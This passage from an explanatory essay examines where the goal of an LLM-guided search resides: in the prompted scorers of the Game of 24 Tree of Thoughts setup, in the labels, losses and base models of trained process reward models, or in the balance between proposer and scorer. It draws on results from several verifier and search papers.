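| Value prompt, example 5 6 6 | The same remark, "likely" | Add 5 × 6 + 6 = 36, delete the remark, change to "sure" |
| Value prompt, example 10 10 11 | "too big", "impossible" | A new reason, since the numbers add up to only 31 |
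| Value prompt, examples 11 12 and 1 3 3 | "impossible" | No edit |
| Answer prompt, instruction | Asks for 24 | Ask for 36 |
| Answer prompt, five worked solutions | Each ends at 24 | New steps and a new answer in each |
| Final check, instruction | Mentions 24 twice | Change both |
| Final check, three correct answers | Each equals 24, "sure" | Three answers that equal 36 |
| Final check, three wrong answers | Two falsely claim "= 24"; one makes 25 | Change the two claims to "= 36"; the third can stay |
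| Program | Looks for a lone 24 | Look for a lone 36 |

The program also has a line that grades the finished answers. The search doesn't use this line, but unless someone edited it, it would mark every answer that correctly reaches 36 as a failure.

The editor can keep all the example inputs, since every set of four numbers in the answer prompt and the final check can also make 36. For example, 5, 5, 5 and 9 make 36 as 9 × (5 − 5 ÷ 5). But replacing "24" with "36" throughout would create false equations such as "10 + 14 = 36" and leave the verdict "too big" unchanged, even though it depends on the target.

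### If only the instruction changes

If someone changes only the first line of the value prompt, the target in the instruction becomes 36 while the examples below it are still scored for 24, and GPT-4 could follow either. Experiments would have to show how reliably models follow a criterion in their prompt, but here the system fails whichever target GPT-4 follows.

If GPT-4 follows the examples, it keeps rating 4 and 6 as "sure" and 4 and 40 as "impossible". The answer prompt, the final check and the program all still use 24 as the target, so the search returns a solution to the old puzzle with no sign of an error.

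If GPT-4 follows the instruction, the search keeps 4 and 40 and reaches 36 in the third step. Because the program still checks for 24, it sends the lone 36 back to the propose prompt, which asks for another step when none remains. In the Wolfram run, GPT-4 was given a lone 12 and wrote "2 * 12 = 24", listing 8, 8 and 24 as the numbers left. It apparently copied the extra numbers from the example in the prompt. A continuation like that cannot win, because Yao's program gives zero points to a four-line solution that lacks the word "answer". A branch that ended at 24 might still be among the five kept, because the program prunes by rank and has no minimum score. If so, GPT-4 would write out its answer, and the branch would pass the final check and win.

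The edit therefore either brings back the old goal or breaks the search, whereas retargeting requires a search that competently pursues 36. A designer could make the system easier to change by dropping the worked examples, as the vote prompt does, or by storing the target once and having the program insert it everywhere. The published prompts are some way from the "one compact element" that a participant in the forum debate described, but either change would bring the design closer to it.

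### Other ways to read a score

Some methods take the score from the model's probabilities instead of a written verdict. RAP, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, can ask the model whether a step is right and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Self-evaluation guided beam search similarly uses the probability of a favourable answer to choose among partial solutions. The criterion is still in the text of the question. If the question is whether a step is correct, the score doesn't reward brevity unless someone rewrites the question.

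LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) combines a prompted rating with a measure of how much the model's own samples agree. The agreement part has no written criterion to edit, because it is higher for whatever the proposer tends to produce. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the user rewrites the rating prompt to favour a new kind of answer. An answer of the new kind with a rating of 0.8 and agreement of 0.1 scores 0.45. A familiar answer with a rating of 0.2 and agreement of 0.9 scores 0.55 and wins. These invented numbers show how a prompt edit can change the ratings without changing which answer the search selects.

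### In the text or in the weights?

The argument that the goal is in the text rests on the change-one-part test. Editing the prompts and one line of code, with GPT-4's weights frozen, reverses which branches the search keeps. The same weights also scored number puzzles, crosswords and essay plans, so the weights alone cannot determine the goal of a given search.

A model needs arithmetic to use the phrase "can reach 24", and the case for locating the goal in the weights starts from this fact. But the same arithmetic would serve a target of 36 equally well, so the fact is weak evidence that the goal is in the weights. Similarly, a chess engine plays worse with a shallow search, but nobody concludes that its goal is in the search depth.

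In creative writing, the goal is harder to find in the prompt's text, because the vote prompt asks only which choice is "most promising" and the writing task asks for a coherent passage without defining coherence. If the votes had been random, the method would have amounted to ordinary plan-then-write prompting. But in a blind comparison of 100 pairs, readers preferred its passages 41 times and the ordinary ones 21 times, and found the other 38 about equally coherent. GPT-4 also rated its passages higher, at 7.56 out of 10 against 6.93, but that is weaker evidence because the same model had chosen the passages. The readers were some of the paper's authors, which is a limitation even with the labels hidden. Still, the votes selected for coherence, and most of that standard must have come from GPT-4's training.

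The published code goes further and leaves the instruction out of the vote prompt, probably by mistake, since the prompt begins "Given an instruction and several choices". The scoring model can therefore infer the goal only from the candidates. The paper's experiments probably did include the instruction, because the voter in one illustration refers to the "required end sentences".

In terms of the faulty thermostat from earlier, the text is the dial and the model's learned standards are the sensor. How much each contributes depends on the criterion. "Equals 36" describes a calculation the model can do and anyone can check, so the text specifies the criterion almost completely. "Coherent" only names a standard, and the model supplies its content. A prompt can select a standard the model has learned or define a new one in terms it can process, but it can't make the model apply a standard that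 depends on distinctions the model is unable to make.

One of the scorer's mistakes came from the value prompt. An example there labels 5, 6 and 6 only "likely", although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24 and the sample solution in Yao's own instructions passes through those numbers. Anyone who notices the error can correct it in a few seconds. The mistake about "agend" came from a gap in GPT-4's vocabulary. A new sentence in the prompt could make GPT-4 less likely to call a clue impossible, but it could not teach GPT-4 every obsolete word. Yao and colleagues suggested letting the model look words up instead.

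## Where is the goal when a trained verifier does the scoring?

Developers train a verifier by collecting solutions, labeling them, and adjusting the verifier's weights until its scores match the labels. The trained verifier contains no sentence like "can reach 24" that anyone could read or edit, so to find out what it rewards, we have to look at what the labels recorded and then check whether the verifier learned that or something easier.

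### How labels become scores

The simplest labels for training a verifier record only whether the final answer is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a fine-tuned GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems. They labelled a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, and trained a second GPT-3 model to predict the label. As they acknowledge, a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning also gets a 1.

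Their verifier was trained to predict the label of the whole solution after every token. Halfway through a solution, the best possible prediction was an estimate of how often solutions that start this way end with the right answer. Labels for complete solutions can therefore train a scorer for partial ones too.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual solution steps. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, and in most of the data labellers stopped at a solution's first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A verifier fine-tuned from GPT-4 on these labels chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and got 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems right. It beat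 majority voting and a verifier trained on final answers.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts instead, which are attempts by a language model to finish a solution from a given step. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer finished the solution eight times from each step, and a program compared the answers with the known one. A step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They trained their verifier on hard labels, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

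Whatever the source of the labels, training usually minimises a cross-entropy loss. For a solution with several steps, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, write it in essence as

L = −Σ [ yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the label of step i, rᵢ is the verifier's score for it between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the steps. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

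Suppose the verifier cannot tell a group of steps apart, and 70 percent of them have the label 1. The cross-entropy loss is smallest if the verifier gives them all a score of 0.7. The score is therefore an estimate of how likely the labelling procedure is to assign a 1. Squared error is also smallest at that score, which may be why Cobbe and colleagues, who used it, found that switching to cross-entropy made almost no difference.

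### What the labels reward

In the jacket problem, opening B wrongly merges the discount and the tax into "15% off". The completer might still reach the correct answer, 66 dollars, in six of its eight rollouts by identifying the mistake and starting again.

| Source of the label | What the label records | Label for opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether this particular solution reached the right answer | 1 if it ends at 66, 0 if it ends at 68 |
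| Human annotator | Whether the step is correct and reasonable | Negative |
| Rollouts, soft label | The share of rollouts that reached the right answer | 0.75 |
| Rollouts, hard label | Whether any rollout reached the right answer | 1 |

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats a high rollout label on a wrong step as noise. It also describes the opposite case, where a correct step gets a low label because the model makes a mistake later. Whether the high label is noise depends on the goal. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer three times in four, 0.75 is an accurate forecast, and it is a bad label only if the goal is to judge whether the step is correct.

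Hard labels are lenient. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.1 that is 0.57, so a step from which the completer fails nine times in ten still gets the label 1 more often than not. Both kinds of rollout label also depend on the completer. A stronger one would succeed from more bad openings and raise their labels, even with the openings unchanged.

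A third source of step labels is a language model prompted to look for errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists this method, along with human annotation and rollouts, as a common way to train a process reward model (PRM). The criterion is written in the labeling model's prompt, but the verifier is trained on the resulting labels, not on the prompt.

### Is the step correct, or is success likely?

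Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that developers had been confusing two kinds of scorer. Their team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had tried to build a PRM from rollout labels, with disappointing results. In their view, a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model forecasts whether the solution will eventually succeed. They say rollout labels train a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some authors define PRMs as forecasters and others as judges of correctness, so the name alone doesn't establish which kind a developer has built.

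The forecast and the judgement of correctness can differ after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels partial solutions instead of isolated steps because later steps inherit an earlier error. Under its definition, every continuation of a flawed partial solution is also flawed. But if the proposer writes B and then corrects the mistake by computing 60 dollars, the forecast chance of reaching 66 goes back up. A shopper who wants only the price should prefer the forecast, while a teacher who wants a worked solution to show a class has reason to prefer the judgement of correctness.

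Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by training verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from different sources. They evaluated the verifiers on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is high only if the verifier does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

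| Labels | Training samples | Right answers in best-of-8 (%) | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data, but it was not the best at selecting answers. The two verifiers trained on Qwen data give the cleanest comparison because they used the same problems and solutions and differed only in their labels. The one trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher at finding errors and 0.6 points lower at selecting answers than the one trained on labels from rollouts. The 0.6-point difference is too small to support a conclusion, especially since plain majority voting beat all four verifiers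 with 66.2 percent, but the difference in error finding is much harder to dismiss.

The difference is largest for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8 percent of these cases, against 38.2 percent for the one trained on human labels. These are averages over four sets, one with only seven cases, but on the largest set, with 259 cases, the figures were 1.2 and 28.2 percent. The first verifier's misses were hardly mistakes by the standard of its labels, since the solutions did reach the right answer.

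### Combining the step scores

Best-of-n needs one number for each solution, so the search has to combine the scores of the steps. The three usual ways are to multiply them, take the lowest, or take the last. Here are invented scores for three solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
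| R | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Solution P ranks third by product, first by minimum and second by last score, and a different solution ranks first under each method. P ranks low by product partly because it has more steps. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias against solutions with more steps in their own method, but they still multiplied the scores because doing so got 78.2 percent of problems right, compared with 77.6 percent using the minimum.

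The right way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. If a verifier forecasts a 50 percent chance of success after each of three steps, the last forecast already takes the whole solution into account, so the chance is 50 percent. Multiplying the three forecasts would wrongly give 12.5 percent. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that verifiers trained on rollout labels did best with the last score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum.

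Multiplication is valid if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a conditional reward model on this rule. The verifier predicts h(t), the probability that step t is the first to enter a "wrong state", given that no earlier step did. The probability of getting through all T steps without entering one is then

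S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T)).

With h at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. For a training solution with the right answer, the loss is −ln S(T), which is small when S(T) is close to 1. For one with a wrong answer that first went wrong at step z, the loss is

−ln(1 − S(T)) − ln[ h(z) · (1 − h(1)) · … · (1 − h(z − 1)) ].

The first term makes the verifier expect failure, and the second makes it place the failure at the right step.

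Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared the conditional model with other verifiers that had the same base model and training data. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, best-of-128 reached 56.6 percent with a conditional model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 54.6 percent with an ordinary PRM and 49.2 percent with an outcome reward model. The gain is modest, and with only eight candidates the ordinary PRM was ahead, at 54.2 percent against 53.0.

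The method links correctness to success partly by definition. A state is wrong if the solution can no longer reach the right answer from it, so a solution that reaches the right answer never passed through a wrong state. Every step of that solution counts as correct, even if the reasoning is faulty. The arithmetic is consistent, but the goal is still the right final answer.

### Labels from a model's own evaluation

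The standards of a prompted scorer can also enter a verifier through its labels. He, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*. Their method, Tree-PLV, grows a tree of possible steps for each training problem and values each step by the share of eight rollouts that reach the right answer. It then pairs alternative steps whose values differ by at least 0.375 and extends each to a complete solution, so that the better step leads to a right answer and the worse one to a wrong answer. The verifier learns to rank the better solution higher, by minimising

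L = −Σ ln σ( r(x, y⁺₁:ᵢ) − r(x, y⁻₁:ᵢ) )

Here r(x, y₁:ᵢ) is the verifier's score for the first i steps of solution y to problem x, and the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse solutions. The function σ turns a difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1, and the sum starts where the solutions diverge. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The verifier's scores rank solutions but are not probabilities.

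For comparison, He and colleagues trained a second verifier. Its training pairs came from a Monte Carlo tree search that used a language model's evaluations of its own steps as values. This verifier was clearly worse than the first at choosing solutions on both GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues' problem set) and MATH500, with every proposer they tried. They conclude that a model does not evaluate its own steps reliably enough.

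This is good evidence about labels, but it does not compare a prompted scorer with a trained verifier during a search, because both scorers were trained verifiers. The rollout labels also had an advantage unrelated to training, since they came from checking answers against the known ones. The two trees came from different search algorithms, so the pairs may have differed in more than their labels. The models were small and are now old, and a stronger model might supply better labels. But if a model's evaluations are systematically wrong, training on them can build the same errors into the verifier's weights.

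### A new problem under the same standard

A PRM takes the problem text as input along with the solution, so changing the problem doesn't require retraining. If the jacket's price rises to 120 dollars, the step "take 25% off, which leaves 60" becomes wrong, and a good verifier will give it a lower score. If number puzzles state their target in the question, a verifier trained on enough different targets could score solutions for a target of 36 instead of 24 with the same weights.

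If a user adds a new criterion to the jacket problem, such as "give the shortest correct explanation", the verifier receives those words too. But if none of its training labels depended on such a request, its training didn't teach it to score by length. Rewarding brevity would require new labels, or a rule outside the verifier that subtracts points for each extra line.

PRMs may use the problem text less than this account assumes. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to a small PRM from the company Skywork and measured how much its scores changed. The scores changed little when the researchers deleted the problem, more when they swapped in a different one, and most when they changed the numbers in the original, especially on GSM8K. In a best-of-16 search over four sets of problems, the verifier raised average accuracy from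 64.4 to 66.5 percent with the problem in its input and to 66.1 percent without it.

Xu, Dong and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a text is consistent more than whether it solves the problem. This weakness is limited, because a written solution usually repeats most of the problem. A verifier can check "Take 25% off 80, which leaves 60" without seeing the question. Changing the numbers has a large effect on the score, which suggests that the verifier compares the solution with the problem when it has both, although the measurement records only the size of the change, not its direction. A verifier that relies on consistency would still fail to catch a solution that correctly answers a slightly different question.

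### Labels, loss, base model or training data?

The selection test from the thermostat and chess examples suggests that the goal is in the labels, the criterion that training applied. The experiments on Qwen data support this, since different labels on the same solutions produced verifiers with different strengths. In a similar test with small models, Lightman and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and varied only the supervision. Step labels produced better selectors than two kinds of outcome label at every amount of data they tried. But once training is over, developers could delete the labels and the scores would stay the same. The verifier then applies whatever its weights encode, which may not be what the labels were meant to teach.

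The training loss can affect which mistakes a verifier makes. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that one Qwen process reward model accepts 95 percent of correct steps but rejects only 31 percent of incorrect ones. They attribute this to training data in which most steps are correct (73 percent in PRM800K) and a cross-entropy loss that treats each step separately. Their alternative, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution. It cut the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69 to 47 percent without new human labels.

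The imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, a general model, also did better on correct steps (83 percent) than on incorrect ones (58 percent), while a PRM called GenPRM-7B did better on incorrect steps (74 percent) than on correct ones (52 percent). Besides changing the loss, PRISM takes later steps from a solution and uses them as examples of bad next steps, even when they are true, because they come too early. This changes the criterion slightly, since a verifier trained this way learns to mark down a solution that skips ahead.

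The base model mostly determines how well the verifier can apply a standard. Chen and colleagues trained verifiers from four base models and tested them on hand-labelled GSM8K solutions. With process labels, accuracy ranged from 67 percent for the very small TinyLlama to 88 percent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model specialised in mathematics. Switching from outcome labels to process labels raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points, so the choice of base model mattered more. The larger model applied the same goal more accurately, much as GPT-4's skill at arithmetic helped it apply the phrase "can reach 24".

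The training data determine which shortcuts will pass for the intended standard, as in the maze where every door was red. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers did not help when training data were scarce, probably because they memorised the right answers to the training problems before learning anything general about correct reasoning. They also found that a small verifier could usefully rank solutions from a much larger proposer, and suspected that it relied on coarse signs of quality in that proposer's writing. Such signs can fail when the proposer changes or the search is large enough to find exceptions. Lightman and colleagues made shortcuts less rewarding by choosing solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed.

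A verifier can even revert to scoring the final answer, the goal that step labels were supposed to replace. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined where open process reward models (PRMs) gave their lowest score, which largely decides a solution's rank when step scores are combined by product or minimum. For four of the PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. The researchers attribute this to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-n results, which count only final answers. Although these models score every step, in practice they behave more like outcome reward models.

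Part of the standard for a good step is set in the scoring code, outside the verifier's weights. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Their verifier gives separate probabilities for positive, neutral and negative, and the scoring code determines whether neutral counts as good. If it does, a correct step that makes no progress is acceptable. Otherwise, the step counts against the solution. Anyone can change this rule without retraining the verifier, but only because the annotators recorded the distinction. In tests by Lightman and colleagues, the choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

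## How much of the result does the scorer decide?

A scorer can only change the odds of answers that the proposer already produces, so part of a search's goal must come from the proposer. A standard formula describes how the scorer and the proposer each contribute in an idealised search that balances a high score against staying close to the proposer.

### Score against closeness

Let p0(y) be the probability that the proposer writes answer y without any search, and r(y) the score of that answer. The idealised search returns y with probability

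p*(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where the sign ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution is the one that maximises

(average score) − β · Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p0(y) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the search's answers depart from the proposer's usual ones. It is zero if the search changes nothing. β sets the penalty for departing, so a smaller β lets the search depart further to get a higher score.

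Suppose the proposer gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the scorer rates them 0 and 1. At β = 1 their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the second answer's probability is 0.27 / 1.17 ≈ 0.23. At β = 0.25 its weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and its probability is 0.86.

Dividing one probability by the other separates the two influences:

p*(second) / p*(first) = [ p0(second) / p0(first) ] · exp( (r(second) − r(first)) / β )

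The proposer's factor gives the second answer odds of 1 to 9. The scorer's factor multiplies those odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.46.

The change-one-part test gives different results at the two settings:

| Change | Chance of the second answer at β = 1 | Chance at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Swap the proposer's two probabilities | 0.96 | 0.998 |
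| Swap the two scores | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At β = 1, swapping the proposer's probabilities changes the result much more than swapping the scores, and the reverse is true at β = 0.25. The goal therefore lies partly in the proposer and partly in the scorer. Harder search gives more weight to the scorer, including its mistakes, but no score can make the search return y if p0(y) is zero.

Real searches don't usually have a β to set, but drawing more candidates has a similar effect to lowering it. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 returns the second answer whenever it appears at least once in 16 draws, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. The formula gives the same result at a β of about 0.27. Best-of-4 would return the second answer only 34 percent of the time. Unlike the formula, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gap between them, so ratings of 0.49 and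 0.51 would work as well as 0 and 1.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, connect the two. They study a softer best-of-k, which draws k answers and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where the temperature T plays the part of β. As k grows, this procedure approaches the formula above. When T is large, so that selection is gentle, they show that it changes the average loss (the badness of the returned answer) by approximately

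( (k − 1) / k ) · ( 1 / T ) · Cov(loss, score).

The covariance is taken over the answers this proposer writes, so the same scorer can have a large effect with one proposer and almost none with another. In the example, if the loss is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, the covariance is −0.09. If the proposer wrote the second answer only once in a hundred, the covariance would be −0.0099, and gentle selection with the same scorer would reduce the loss by about a ninth as much.

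### One proposer, two scorers

We need experiments that swap the scorer and keep the rest of the search the same to learn how good actual scorers are, because we can't work that out from the formula. There are fewer of these experiments than you'd expect from the number of papers on search.

The main results for Width-Limited Tree Search, the depth-capped algorithm by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, do not isolate the scorer's effect, because the proposer and the problems changed too. The algorithm averaged 62.4 percent with the trained PRM and 38.4 percent with Qwen3-8B scoring its own steps, but the two proposers already differed without search, scoring 39.6 and 24.9 percent respectively.

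A smaller experiment in the same paper comes much closer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer, the same problems and the same search rules, but replaced the trained PRM with Llama itself, prompted for the same kind of Yes-or-No verdict as the Qwen3 models. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Q* and ABMCTS-A are tree searches designed to use less computation than ordinary MCTS.

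| Search rule | Llama scoring itself, prompted | Trained PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Beam search | 42.5 | 56.9 |
| MCTS | 42.1 | 56.1 |
| Q* | 40.5 | 57.7 |
| ABMCTS-A | 41.4 | 55.0 |
| Width-Limited Tree Search | 45.1 | 62.4 |

Changing the scorer moved accuracy by 14 to 17 points, depending on the search rule, while changing the search rule moved it by at most 5 points with the prompted scorer and 8 with the trained one. Plain best-of-16 with the trained scorer beat every tree search with the prompted scorer, and best-of-16 with the prompted scorer was hardly better than no search.

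That is strong evidence that the choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of search rule in this setting. It is weaker evidence that training a scorer works better than prompting one, because the swap also changed the base model. The PRM was built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which may know more mathematics than Llama. The swap also meant that the model generating the solutions no longer judged its own work.

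Halder and Pehlevan's GSM8K results present the same difficulty. Selecting solutions with a PRM raised a Llama model's accuracy from 77 to 87 percent. Selecting them with Mistral-7B, a general model prompted to rate solutions from 0 to 10, raised it by only 1 percent. The PRM was trained for mathematical verification but also came from a mathematics-specialised family, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from training it to score.

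### The same model, prompted and trained

The cleanest comparison prompts a model to score and then trains a copy of the same model to do it. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) did this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* with CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing programs. The model both proposed and scored database queries that answered questions in English. To get a score, the researchers asked it whether a query was correct and took the probability of "Yes". For the trained version, they fine-tuned a copy to answer the same question, using correct queries and wrong ones that the proposer had written.

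They also gave both scorers some help from an ordinary program, which ran each query. A query that failed to run got a score of zero, and the scorer could see the first few rows of what the others returned. These are the results, in percent, on 400 examples from a dataset called Spider:

| Scorer | Pairs in which it prefers the correct query | Accuracy with reranking | Accuracy with tree search |
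|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 58.2 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Prompted, sees execution results | 83.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuned, sees execution results | 88.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Perfect | | 71.0 | 76.2 |

Reranking is another name for best-of-n. CodeLlama got 62.3 percent right without any search, by always writing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). All three scorers therefore lowered accuracy, though the fine-tuned one lowered it least.

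Training improved reranking by 4 points and tree search by half a point. Running the queries improved the prompted scorer's reranking by 8 points and needed no training. On Bird, a harder dataset, fine-tuning without execution results raised reranking from 13.3 to 14.3 percent and lowered tree search from 13.3 to 13.0. The effects of training are small compared with the 14 to 17 points in the Llama experiment, which supports the suspicion that the different base model accounted for some of that gap. The tasks and the amount of training differ too much to estimate how much of the gap it accounted for.

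Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make the comparison with reasoning models in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They built three scorers from each base model. The first was the base model with a prompt. The second was a conventional PRM, a classifier trained on about 712,000 step labels from the human-labelled dataset PRM800K. The third, ThinkPRM, writes out its checks before giving a verdict on each step. To train it, they prompted a larger reasoning model to check solutions, kept 1,000 of its written checks whose verdicts agreed with the human labels, and fine-tuned the base model on those. This used only about 8,000 step labels, and even their largest verifier took under five hours to train on one GPU.

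In a beam search with a small Llama model as the proposer, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the conventional PRM by about 5 points and also beat the prompted scorer. The test had only 100 problems, so the 5-point gap is about five problems. But ThinkPRM also matched or beat the other two in best-of-n on the same problems with a larger model and a different proposer, which makes the ordering easier to believe.

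Khalifa and colleagues found that the prompted scorer often gave no usable verdict because it tried to solve the problem itself, used the wrong format, or looped until it ran out of tokens. These failures had little to do with its standards. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the smallest model's F1 score for finding errors by more than 70 points. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught it enough mathematics to explain that gain. More likely, they taught it to finish checking a solution and give a verdict. A trained scorer that beats a prompted one may therefore have the same goal and simply report its judgements more reliably.

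Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, but the conventional PRM generalized less well to other subjects. ThinkPRM beat it by 8 points on physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems. The physics set has 86 questions, so the 8-point lead amounts to about seven questions.

### Judges trained on whole answers

"Trained" covers a lot, and a scorer trained for one kind of judgement may do poorly at another. JETTS, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, tests this by putting ten judges to work inside searches with up to eight proposers. It measures a judge's helpfulness as

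h = (judge's accuracy − greedy accuracy) / (perfect selector's accuracy − greedy accuracy).

If a proposer gets 60 percent right with greedy decoding and a perfect selector would get 80, a judge with h = 0.177 gets about 63.5 percent. A negative h means the proposer would have done better without the judge.

| Scorer | Reranking ten answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 0.177 | 0.138 |
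| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | |
| PRM with 7 billion parameters | | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The columns cover different tasks (only reranking includes instruction following), so scores are best compared within a column. Judges matched or beat outcome reward models at choosing among complete answers, but in beam search the best judge did worse than a PRM a tenth of its size. Judges also had to be large to do well at reranking. The best had 70 billion parameters, and no smaller judge scored above 0.05 on either task, while the outcome reward models had between 8 and 27 billion.

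The beam-search result compares two kinds of trained model, one of which was trained on steps, so it is not evidence against prompting. All ten judges were fine-tuned for evaluation, though none was designed for partial answers. The only purely prompted scorer in JETTS was an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which was used just for reranking and did about as well as greedy decoding.

Lack of practice on partial answers doesn't fully explain the judges' weakness. Zhou and colleagues also had the proposer finish each partial answer first, so that the judge always evaluated a complete one. This helped seven of the ten judges on mathematics and five on code, and hurt the rest. It also helped the PRM on mathematics. Judges that were good at reranking tended to gain, while weaker ones tended to do better with partial answers, perhaps because shorter text is easier to check.

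Majority voting is a useful check here because it has no scorer and returns whatever answer the proposer gives most often. No judge reliably beat it on mathematics. On GSM8K, only two of the 70-billion-parameter judges improved on it substantially, and only for relatively weak proposers. So a good result from a search with a judge doesn't prove that the judge's standards produced it, since the proposer's most frequent answer might have been just as good.

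### How accurate must a scorer be?

Chen, White and colleagues simulated scorers from the known answers so they could vary the scorer's accuracy without changing anything else. Each scorer returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Reranking's accuracy rose steadily with τ. Tree search did worse than reranking when τ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook it. On the database tasks, none of the methods beat greedy decoding until τ reached about 0.8.

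One plausible reason for the difference is that errors compound when a search makes several decisions in a row. If a search had to make four correct choices and could never go back, a scorer that was right 80 percent of the time would get all four right in 41 percent of cases, and one that was right 90 percent of the time would do so in 66 percent. A tree search can go back in principle, but Chen, White and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial query had a high score, their search hardly explored anything else.

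The real scorers fit the pattern. The best one in the Spider table rated the correct query higher in 88.5 percent of pairs, just short of the threshold, and it scored 67.5 with tree search and 70.3 with reranking. With this scorer, reranking got 28 examples right that tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the scorer rated a wrong query above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct query, so a better scorer might not have been enough. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

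People sometimes quote the 90 percent figure as a general requirement, and I don't think it can bear that weight.

The threshold comes from one tree search with one 13-billion-parameter proposer from 2023. Width-Limited Tree Search beat best-of-16 by 5 points even when Llama judged its own outputs so poorly that best-of-16 gained almost nothing, so a different search rule can evidently work with a weaker scorer. A prompted model could also still meet the threshold. GPT-4-Turbo, with only a prompt, preferred the correct solution in 93.8 percent of GSM8K pairs in early 2024, although Chen, White and colleagues found it too expensive to use in the full search.

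### Three scorers on the Game of 24

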